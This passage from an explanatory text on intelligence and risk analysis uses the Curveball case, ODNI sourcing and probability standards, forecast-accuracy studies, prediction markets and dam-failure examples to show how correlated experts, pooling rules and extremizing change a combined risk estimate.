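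Doubts about Curveball circulated inside the CIA without reaching the people who relied on him. The head of one of its regional divisions said that a representative of the foreign service told him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. The representative added that his service would officially deny this. The division head passed the warning on but thought it minor, because he assumed the claims about mobile factories had other sources. The CIA's head of operations and his deputy later told the Commission that they also had not known how much depended on Curveball.

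At a meeting on 19 December, an official from the division argued that analysts should not rely on Curveball because nobody had vetted him. The CIA's analyst on Iraqi biological weapons replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The official answered that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. The aide who had called the meeting considered the analyst, who knew the reports better, the expert on the case, although the official knew more about Curveball himself. The aide's written summary played down the doubts.

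The division head says he later warned both the CIA's deputy director and Tenet, but neither remembers this. The Commission concluded that the criticism became milder when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that anyone told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the criticism. Powell spent days removing weak material from his speech on Iraq to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, but the speech still included Curveball's claims.

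It also included the claims of the man whom Defense HUMINT had already declared a fabricator. The service had issued a warning about him but had not recalled his report or attached the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise the report as his. A Defense HUMINT official who knew of the warning attended two meetings to check Powell's speech but did not realise that the passage came from this man.

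The Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts. It mostly blamed their strong prior belief that Iraq had such weapons, which made Curveball's word seem sufficient. It thought that even an informant with no known credibility problems would have been a weak basis for so broad a conclusion.

### Grading the source and the report separately

The estimate described Curveball as an Iraqi defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". Analysts apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they meant he was trustworthy. During the Second World War, British naval intelligence had developed a system, now called the Admiralty code, that grades the source and the information separately. A letter grades the source's reliability, based mainly on past performance, and a number grades the credibility of the particular piece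 of information. NATO countries still use versions of the code.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

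A careful grader could have given Curveball's reports F2 or F3, which mean plausible information from someone whose reliability nobody could judge. Either grade would have been a much clearer warning than "credible". The code would still not have prevented every mistake. The highest credibility grade requires confirmation from independent sources, and a grader who mistook the exile group's fabricator for an independent witness might have wrongly awarded it, an error that readers could not detect from the grade alone.

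Experiments by Daniel Irwin, David Mandel and colleagues suggest that the pairs of grades are also hard to interpret. The researchers asked two small groups of professional analysts how likely information was to be accurate, given various combinations of letter and number. As the two grades diverged, the analysts agreed less with one another and were less consistent when they judged the same combination again. The code is therefore least clear when a trusted source reports something improbable or an untrustworthy one reports something likely, which are the cases that justify having two grades.

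### Tracing a claim to its origin

The alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq shows why analysts need to see the origin of a claim as well as its grade. The CIA circulated three reports on the deal from a foreign intelligence service, and later concluded that they were based on forged documents. According to *Case Study*, American agencies could have examined the documents as early as October 2002 but took months to do so. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it immediately recognised the forgery. Among other errors, one document mentioned a meeting on Wednesday 7 July 2000, but that date was a Friday.

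The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets citation rules for their analysts. Its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires an endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The analyst must cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form. If a briefing repeats a cable that repeats an informant's report, the endnote should normally cite the report. The analyst also describes anything that affects the source's quality, such as access, motives, possible bias or the age of the information.

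Analysts then assess the evidence as a whole in a source summary statement. They identify the sources that matter most to the main judgments and explain which ones are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". In 2002, an honest statement would have had to disclose that the claim about the mobile factories depended on one man whom no American agency had vetted.

The summary statement is the part of the directive most likely to reveal that sources share an origin, but ODNI only "strongly encourages" it. Endnotes are compulsory, but under the directive a source can be a person, a document, a single passage or a tweet, so ten endnotes can lead back to one informant. In an emergency, analysts may circulate a report without the sourcing and add it within 30 days. They remove the sourcing from public versions, so outside readers cannot check how many independent sources an assessment has.

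### Separating likelihood from confidence

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, covers how analysts express uncertainty. When they describe how likely something is, they must use one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same seven ranges:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
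| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A risk of 1 in 10,000 is below the bottom of this scale, since the lowest band starts at 1%, which is a hundred times higher. An analyst who called the risk "remote" would be using the same word as for a 5% risk, which is 500 times as likely. The word would also have covered both the Shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, so a reader would not have known that they disagreed. Under Directive 203, analysts should consider alternatives when an improbable event could have serious effects, but they cannot use its vocabulary to rank such events by probability, so anyone comparing rare catastrophes has to use numbers.

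The directive treats analytic confidence, a rating of how well founded a judgment is, separately from likelihood. The rating depends on the quality and quantity of the sources, on the reasoning and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. To keep readers from confusing confidence with likelihood, the directive bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence.

For example, if one missile has failed in 2 of 10 tests and another in 200 of 1,000, an analyst might give each a 20% chance of failing next time, but the second estimate has much more evidence behind it. If each missile then fails its next test, the failure rate rises to 27% for the first and barely changes for the second. On this interpretation, low confidence means that a little new information could change the estimate considerably.

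The agencies have struggled to agree on what confidence means. A National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released, with information up to April 2019, gives the history. The 2002 Iraq estimate used confidence levels without explaining them. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Agencies wrote their own criteria, which all emphasised source quality, but only some also counted assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. After complaints from senior readers, a deputy director told analysts in 2013 to state likelihood and confidence separately, and the 2015 directive adopted the rule. The confusion continued, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

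The paper attributes part of the problem to the concept of confidence itself, because the same evidence determines both the probability and the confidence rating. In one example, an analyst writes that a country will almost certainly invade its neighbour tomorrow, but that she has low confidence in this judgment. The paper calls this nonsensical, because if her evidence is poor, she has no grounds for near-certainty, and her probability should already be closer to how often such invasions happen. Low confidence in a *low* probability of invasion can make sense, since invasions are rare and she may know little beyond that.

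Very small probabilities of catastrophe raise the same problem. Someone who estimates a risk at one in a billion but says she has low confidence in her model still needs to include the chance that the model is wrong in the probability itself, as Ord and colleagues' formula does. Readers can use a confidence rating to judge how fragile an estimate is, but the rating cannot replace that calculation.

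The paper sets out four options: clearer guidance, a more rigorous version of the levels, a different system, or no change. It does not choose among them, and recommends more research on whether the levels are useful at all. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried a different system in 1976, using percentages for the probability that a judgment was correct and letters for confidence in the source material, but dropped it.

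Checking whether analysts follow the standards is also difficult. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises research by Marcoci and colleagues on how consistently people can rate intelligence reports against those standards. Single raters were unreliable, and dependable ratings required a group of at least three.

### Comparing hypotheses

Directive 203 also requires analysts to evaluate rival explanations. The best-known technique for this is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. She then tries to reject hypotheses, and favours the one with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it. This is meant to counter confirmation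 bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

In the Iraq case, the method would have made analysts record the wall as evidence against the mobile factories, but they could still have marked it as consistent with a programme that Iraq was hiding. The table alone also doesn't stop an analyst from entering one informant's reports on many separate lines. One step in Heuer's instructions would have helped. The analyst asks how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items and what would follow if those were wrong.

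The few controlled tests of the analysis of competing hypotheses have been discouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Those trained in it did not follow all the steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who did not. Two simple statistical steps, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts, together reduced the average error by 61%.

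Dhami and Mandel worked on both studies. Each study tested recently trained analysts on artificial problems, so neither shows how the technique performs with experienced users over months. But agencies adopted the technique without evidence that it worked, and neither study provides any.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Agencies rarely measure whether their forecasts come true. The main exception is the Canadian government's strategic assessment unit, where Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. The forecasts were well calibrated and discriminated well between events that happened and events that did not, and 94% were on the correct side of 50%. Their main fault was underconfidence. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. For a randomly chosen pair of events, one that happened and one that did not, senior analysts' forecasts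 gave the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for junior analysts.

The sample leaves out many of the unit's judgments. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Analysts had assigned numbers to 1,943 of these, and 1,562 of those had clear outcomes. A few further exclusions left 1,514. To test whether the selection had made the analysts look more accurate, Mandel and Barnes added back the forecasts too vague for a number and treated each as 50%. The Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still good. It was also good, at 0.090, when they instead added back the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and gave them partial credit.

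The analysts were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious when they must defend their work to sceptical managers and officials. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, by Mandel and Tetlock, argues that training which warns only against overconfidence can make such analysts even less confident in their forecasts. An agency cannot know which correction its analysts need until it scores their forecasts and finds out whether they are overconfident or underconfident.

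Even a correction based on good records can be dangerous for rare events. The Canadian unit used nine probabilities, with nothing between 0 and 10%. Mandel and Barnes also tested a version of their formula for making forecasts more extreme that used only these nine values. It improved average calibration, but it changed every 10% to zero and every 90% to certainty. That may matter little for an ordinary political forecast, but a government that received a 10% warning of a catastrophe as zero would have no reason to prepare.

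A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and scored 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. It again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. Skill was just as good among the reports' key judgments, which is evidence that analysts did not do well just by making easy forecasts. Many of the remaining 44% were too imprecise to score and probably also left readers unsure what to expect.

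Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed the whole Canadian programme in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* and added that accuracy falls substantially when readers interpret the probability words for themselves. A minister may therefore take a poorly calibrated probability from an analyst's well-calibrated forecast. For this reason, Mandel and Irwin recommend putting numerical probabilities in the reports that readers receive. Mandel co-wrote all three Canadian studies, and the last one reanalyses data from the earlier ones, so they are not three independent confirmations of analysts' skill.

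### Did a prediction market do better?

In a prediction market, people trade shares whose value depends on whether an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. American intelligence agencies ran one on a classified network, using points instead of money. Thousands of people took part, several hundred of them regularly. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with conventional intelligence reports, using 99 questions drawn from 41 reports that expert analysts from several agencies had written together.

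The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market read them and estimated the probability each one implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the outcome than the analysts' estimates. For example, if a report implied 60% and the event happened, a market price of about 71% would be closer by that amount.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objects that the comparison partly measured the five readers. They had given their own forecasts on each question before reading the report, and could hardly forget these when interpreting it. The correlation between their own forecasts and the ones they attributed to the reports was 0.52. The readers who forecast best themselves also produced the most accurate interpretations. He rescored all the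 forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better:

| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the reports | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

The readers' initial forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, although each reader had worked alone. This undermines the claim that the market did well because it combined many people's opinions. Mandel also points out that market participants could choose their questions and change their forecasts, and that they probably included more people who enjoy forecasting and are good at it. Analysts writing reports usually have assigned topics and deadlines.

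The lowest score in the table deserves caution because Mandel gives it a standard deviation of 0.355, almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.150. A spread that large would require nearly all of these forecasts to be either exactly right or completely wrong, which is implausible for analysts using a scale from 0 to 100%. Stastny and Lehner also found that reading the reports did not make readers more accurate on average.

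The interpreted reports may have scored worse because the experts who wrote them forecast badly, or because their forecasts lost accuracy when someone else converted the words to numbers. The study cannot separate these explanations, though the Canadian finding about readers' interpretations makes the second one plausible. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to conventional analysts and to the market, with some analysts using numbers from the start. Forecasting tournaments already compare individuals and groups in this way, but agencies have seldom allowed such tests of their own reports.

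### One bad judgment in a good record

An agency with the Canadian unit's record could still make the Curveball mistake, and its average score would barely change, because the score counts every forecast equally, whether it concerns a minor cabinet reshuffle or the grounds for a war. If the unit had added one more forecast to its 1,514, giving 95% to something that turned out to be false, its mean Brier score would have risen from 0.0740 to about 0.0745.

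Mandel and Barnes scored only forecasts of future events, because their outcomes can be checked. The claim that Iraq already had biological weapons was a judgment about the present, so their scoring might have left this mistake out. Such judgments may remain untested until someone gains access to the place in question, which in this case took an invasion.

If ten forecasts rely on the same informant and that informant is lying, all ten may be wrong. Years of good forecasts based on other sources don't show whether a new informant is honest.

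For a judgment with serious consequences, an analyst can remove the most important source and see what remains. Analysts in the Livermore earthquake study did this when they reran a calculation with four ground-motion experts instead of five. The aide who called the December 2002 meeting on Curveball later told the Commission that, without Curveball, the assessment of Iraq's biological weapons had one other human source, "but not much more".

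## How shared evidence and the pooling rule change the estimate

When several experts estimate the same risk, an analyst usually has to combine their answers into one number. That number is less reliable if the experts drew on the same evidence, since ten estimates based on one source can mislead as badly as the 100 reports from the informant Curveball did. The number also depends on the rule used to pool the estimates. When most of the experts think the risk is small, two common rules can give results that differ almost tenfold.

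### The effective number of experts

Ten hydrologists estimate how much water a river would carry in an extreme flood. How much their average improves on a typical single estimate depends on r, the correlation between any two hydrologists' errors. An r of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and an r of 1 means all ten make the same mistake.

Assume that the n experts are unbiased and that each one's errors have the same variance, σ². The variance of the sum of their errors then consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides the total by n², so the error of the average has variance

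σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent experts with the same accuracy would have an error variance of σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of experts, m, is the number of independent experts whose average would be as precise as the panel's. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. With r = 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more experts cannot raise m above 2.

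| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 experts | 10 experts | 50 experts | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because each error has a shared part, with variance rσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)σ², and averaging reduces only the individual part. For the engineers who all relied on one hydrological study of their dam, the shared part is the error from that study.

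The formula also shows that a geologist with separate evidence can add more than another engineer. Ten engineers with r = 0.5 are worth 1.82 independent experts, and an eleventh engineer of the same kind raises this to 1.83. Adding a geologist instead, whose errors are typically 50% larger but unrelated to the engineers', would raise it to about 2.1 even if the analyst gave all eleven estimates equal weight. Giving her estimate the best possible weight, about a fifth, would raise it to almost 2.3.

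Clemen and Winkler concentrated on normally distributed errors, which make the mathematics manageable and which they considered a reasonable approximation in many cases. The formula for the variance of a simple average does not require normality, but it does assume that the experts are unbiased. If all ten hydrologists overestimate the flow by 20%, so will their average. When some pairs of experts share more evidence than others, the formula still holds for a simple average if r is the mean correlation across all pairs. Other ways of combining opinions are harder to analyse, and Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, could sometimes give only upper and lower bounds on the number of independent experts equivalent to a panel.

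As the earlier comparison of two experts showed, averaging stops helping when one is much less accurate than the other. If their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error variance of 1.75, so the pair is worth only 0.57 of the better expert. The weight that the worse expert should get is

(s₁² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the better and the worse expert. In this example it is exactly zero. With a higher correlation it becomes negative, which means that the analyst should move her estimate away from the worse expert's. This sounds perverse, but the worse expert's answer contains a magnified version of the mistake that both share, so the gap between their answers indicates its direction. To use this, an analyst would need to know r much more precisely than she usually does.

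### Why experts agree

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Broomell and Budescu collect correlations between experts from earlier research: 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In another study they cite, 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine, who all had the same five pieces of information, forecast how many pages it would sell in a year. Their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. Broomell and Budescu infer that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. However, the formula for the effective number requires correlations between errors, and not all of these figures measure that. Experts' estimates can also correlate because they are accurate.

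Broomell and Budescu treat an expert's opinion as a weighted average of several indicators plus some random error. For instance, two hydrologists might predict floods from rainfall and snowpack, with one giving rainfall two-thirds of the weight and the other giving snowpack two-thirds. Without random error, their predictions have a correlation of 0.8 even if rainfall and snowpack are uncorrelated, and 0.93 if rainfall and snowpack have a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, the predictions would still have a correlation of 0.5 if one hydrologist used only rainfall and the other used only snowpack. Experts who use different data are therefore not independent if the data are correlated.

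Random error lowers the correlation between experts in this model. A panel can therefore look more diverse simply because its members are careless.

### Disagreement does not prove accuracy

An identity that the economist Scott Page popularised as the "diversity prediction theorem" relates disagreement to accuracy. If T is the true value, xᵢ is one expert's estimate and x̄ is the average of all the estimates, then

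(x̄ − T)² = mean of (xᵢ − T)² − mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the average estimate equals the experts' mean squared error minus the variance of their estimates. This follows from writing each error xᵢ − T as (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − T), where T is the true value and x̄ is the average estimate, then squaring it and averaging over the experts. The cross term disappears because the deviations from x̄ add up to zero. The identity also holds for probabilities, with the outcome (1 or 0) as T, so the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the forecasters' mean score.

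It is tempting to conclude that a panel becomes more accurate by disagreeing more. That follows only if the individual errors stay the same size, and they usually grow as the estimates spread out. Here are three panels estimating a flow whose true value is 100 cubic metres per second:

| Panel | Estimates | Mean squared individual error | Variance of estimates | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
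| A | 130, 140, 150 | 1,667 | 67 | 1,600 |
| B | 100, 140, 180 | 2,667 | 1,067 | 1,600 |
| C | 60, 100, 140 | 1,067 | 1,067 | 0 |

The members of panel B disagree with each other far more than those of panel A, but both panels' averages are off by 40. Panel C has as much disagreement as panel B, and its average is exactly right. An analyst who does not know the true flow can calculate only the variance, and she cannot tell from it which of these panels she has.

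Close agreement is just as ambiguous. Under the assumptions behind the effective number, the expected sample variance of the estimates is (1 − r)σ². Ten experts whose errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 will typically show the same spread as ten whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.75. But the average of the independent experts' estimates has an error variance of 0.1, compared with 3.1 for the correlated experts.

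### Three pooling rules on one panel

Five experts might put the probability that a dam will fail within the next year at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. An analyst could combine these estimates by taking the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. For the geometric mean of odds, she converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log odds.

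| Rule | All five experts | Without the 40% expert | With 0.1% lowered to one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.3% | 1.65% | 9.3% |
| Median | 1% | 0.75% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The expert who estimated 40% accounts for 86% of the mean, much as an outlier can dominate an average of earthquake hazard estimates. The geometric mean of odds is less sensitive to her estimate but much more sensitive to very low ones. If the most optimistic expert says one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the pooled estimate falls from 1.7% to 0.1%, and if he says zero, the pooled estimate is also zero. An analyst who uses the geometric mean should therefore first apply Ord and colleagues' correction for the chance that an argument is flawed.

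The arithmetic mean is appropriate if one of the five experts has the right model of the dam and the analyst has no idea which. Each model then has a 20% chance of being right, and the probability of failure is the average of the five estimates. Averaging log odds fits better when the experts weigh similar evidence and make random errors in judging its strength. The forum discussion *Why do you choose an arithmetic mean for aggregating these estimates?* gives three arguments for log odds as the default: it seems to work better in practice, Bayes' rule makes log odds the natural unit of evidence, and the method has a property called external Bayesianity.

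That property means it makes no difference whether the experts learn a new fact before or after pooling. Suppose an inspector finds a crack that is ten times as likely in a dam about to fail as in a sound one. This multiplies everyone's odds by ten, and the geometric mean of odds goes from 1.7% to 15% in either order. If the analyst instead averages probabilities, she gets 51% by averaging before the update and 27% by averaging after it. The results differ because the crack is also evidence in favour of the expert who had expected the dam to fail, and averaging with equal weights after the discovery ignores that.

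Methods based on log odds have done well in practice. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, found that correcting each forecaster's calibration and then averaging in log odds improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging. This does not settle which rule to use for rare disasters, because the lowest forecast scores best in every year without a disaster.

### Whether to count the outlier

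Before choosing a rule, the analyst should ask the fifth expert why she said 40%. She may have evidence the others lack, such as an unpublished inspection showing water seeping through the foundation. In that case, the analyst should show the inspection to the other four and ask them again, because any average that includes their old estimates would dilute her evidence.

The expert may also have misread the question. A 40% chance of failure over a century is about 0.5% a year, which is what the second expert said. Her estimate should count for little if she cannot support it with logic or data, the test Budnitz and colleagues proposed for outliers. If she is repeating a warning from someone already on the panel, counting her separately would count that person's evidence twice.

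Sometimes the analyst cannot find out. If the failure would do great harm, she should then be reluctant to drop the fifth expert's estimate entirely. Suppose she gives that expert's reasoning a 5% chance of being right and otherwise accepts the other four experts' mean of 1.65%. Her estimate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1.65%, or about 3.6%. More than half of it comes from an expert who she thinks is almost certainly wrong. The median would not show this influence, because it would be 1% whether the fifth expert said 40% or 2%.

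The size of the potential loss determines how much the disagreement matters. A repair that costs $2 million and would prevent a $100 million disaster is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 2%. The mean of all five estimates exceeds this threshold, but the median and the geometric mean of odds do not. Without the fifth expert's estimate, none of the three does. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the repair is worthwhile under every rule, with or without her estimate.

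### Extremizing

Mandel and Barnes moved intelligence forecasts away from 50% to correct the analysts' underconfidence. Forecasters often make the same adjustment, called extremizing, to pooled probabilities because each member of the group may hold different evidence.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates the effect of shared evidence with a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads as the fair one, so a forecaster who sees the flip should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. A second forecaster who sees a different flip of the same coin, also heads, should give the same forecast. Two heads are four times as likely with the two-headed coin, so the correct pooled probability is 4/5.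 If both forecasters saw the same flip, it is still 2/3. The individual forecasts are identical in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from them alone whether to extremize, or move the average forecast closer to 0 or 1.

A common formula, used by Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the pooled probability. It multiplies the log odds by a, so any a above 1 moves the probability away from 50%. Baron and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. Near the ends of the scale, random errors mostly point inwards: a forecaster whose estimate should be 99% can go only one point too high but can go far too low. This pulls the mean towards 50%, though not the median. The other reason affects both. Forecasters know that they lack some of the available information and hold back accordingly,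 but a group with varied information lacks less of it than each member does.

Baron and colleagues tested the formula on forecasts of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, 1,973 people took part. The analysis used 80 two-answer questions and split the forecasters by self-rated expertise on each question. For the more expert half, the best value of a, which sets the amount of extremizing, was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. Extremizing improved the mean's Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. The less expert half needed more extremizing, with an a of 3.08 for the mean, and its score improved from 0.196 to 0.139. Baron and colleagues suggest that experts shift their forecasts toward 50% less because they think they have more of the information.

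Like Mandel and Barnes, they tuned the formula to the same forecasts they scored, which probably makes the result look better than it is. They also report finding cases in later research where the best a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) develops a related method with a single parameter, using data from more than 1,300 experts.

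*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging experts' log odds and then extremizing the result as a state-of-the-art method. It adds that the more the experts' information overlaps, the less extremizing is appropriate.

Extremizing can produce absurd results when experts share evidence. The twelve engineers relied on one flood study, so their pooled estimate should stay at 1 in 5,000, but with a = 2.5 the formula turns it into 1 in 1.8 billion.

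Shared evidence can even justify moving the average forecast toward 50%, the opposite of extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two experts predict whether a borrower will default. Both start by considering every default rate equally likely. Each then sees two past loans, one of which is the same for both. One expert sees two defaults and says 75%. The other sees one default and one repayment and says 50%. The shared loan must be a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. Together they have therefore seen three loans, two of which defaulted, and the right answer is 60%. The average of their forecasts is 62.5%, which is too high because it counts the shared default twice. If all four loans had been different, the right answer would have been 67%, and extremizing would have helped.

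For small risks there is a further problem, because 50% is the wrong starting point. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% there is a stronger statement than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%. Extremizing should move a forecast away from the base rate, which may mean moving it towards 50%. When the experts' evidence is entirely separate, the pooled odds are

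base-rate odds × (expert 1's odds / base-rate odds) × (expert 2's odds / base-rate odds) × …

Suppose that dams of a certain type fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and that two engineers have each found a different warning sign and raised their estimate to 1 in 1,000. If the signs are independent, both in dams that fail and in dams that do not, the pooled probability is about 1 in 100. The usual formula with a = 2.5 gives about 1 in 32 million, because it moves estimates below 50% closer to zero, even when each estimate reflects evidence of a higher risk.

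*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* also derives how far to move from the base rate when experts share some of their information. On a transformed probability scale, the total weight on k similar experts is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the experts' information rather than between their errors. The formula has the same form as the effective number of experts. If the experts all know the same things, the total weight is 1 and there is no reason to extremize. The method outperformed its rivals on mortgage defaults and defective used cars, but the forecasts came from algorithms, and the weights could be fitted to thousands of past outcomes.

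An analyst of a catastrophe that has never happened has no past outcomes to work from, and often no agreed base rate. She may not know which direction to extremize in, let alone how far. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the extremizing factor gives analysts an extra parameter to choose. For a small risk, that choice can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Leaving the pooled estimate alone is therefore safer unless the analyst can state the base rate and identify which evidence each expert holds separately.

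### Measuring dependence

An analyst can start by listing the data, models, teachers, employers and funders behind each expert's estimate. Broomell and Budescu cite shared reports, similar training and discussion among experts as the usual reasons for overlap. Using several language models as experts would raise the same concern if they were trained on much the same text.

Suppose the list shows that the three lowest estimates for the dam, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, all come from one flood model. The analyst could first pool those three into one estimate, then pool that with the other two. This raises the mean from 9.3% to 15%, the median from 1% to 5%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.7% to 4.8%. Grouping can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule. Grouping treats the three experts as complete duplicates, which may overstate their overlap if they checked the model separately. An analyst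 could also choose groups that give the answer she wants, so she should decide on them before seeing the estimates.

If the experts have answered earlier questions whose answers are now known, an analyst can measure their dependence directly. For each question, she calculates the mean squared error of the individuals and the squared error of their average. She then averages both over all the questions and divides the first by the second. If the individuals' figure is 400 and the panel's is 220, the ratio is about 1.8, which means the panel has been as accurate as the average of about 1.8 independent, unbiased experts with the same individual error. Any bias the experts share also lowers this ratio.

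Measuring the correlation between two experts' errors takes many questions. With ten questions and an observed correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.86. The questions also have to test the assumptions behind the experts' risk estimates. Hydrologists may make unrelated errors about next month's river level and still share a method of extrapolating to a flood larger than any on record. Weighting experts by their scores on short-term questions does not remove this problem, because several high scorers may share the same method.

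The analyst can also report how the result changes when she leaves out each expert, or each group that shares a model:

| Left out | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.3% | 1% | 1.7% |
| The 0.1% expert | 11.6% | 3% | 3.5% |
| The 0.5% expert | 11.5% | 3% | 2.4% |
| The 1% expert | 11.4% | 2.75% | 2.0% |
| The 5% expert | 10.4% | 0.75% | 1.3% |
| The 40% expert | 1.65% | 0.75% | 0.7% |
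| All three who used the flood model | 22.5% | 22.5% | 15.8% |

The median, which analysts often choose for its stability, triples when either of the two lowest experts is removed. With only five experts and such wide disagreement, no rule gives a stable answer. Leaving out the flood model changes the median and the geometric mean of odds more than leaving out any one person, which a reader could not tell from the individual rows alone. If all five experts had used the model, removing people would not have revealed the dependence, and the analyst would have had to ask each expert for an estimate without it.

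Without outcomes, the analyst can't tell how correlated the experts' errors are, because the spread of their answers depends on both their accuracy and their correlation. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reports that a pooled distribution is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence, so the analyst should show the result under several assumptions about it. For the dam, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, which is treated here as an estimate of the probability that someone with all the available evidence would give. If the experts' errors in log odds are unbiased and equally large on average, a range of one standard error around 1.7% runs from 0.6% to 5% when the correlation r is 0, from 0.1% to 21% when r is 0.5, and from 0.01% to 74% when r is 0.8. The five answers can't show which range is right, so the analyst has to choose r from what she knows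 about the experts' sources, and readers can question her choice only if she states it.

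## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

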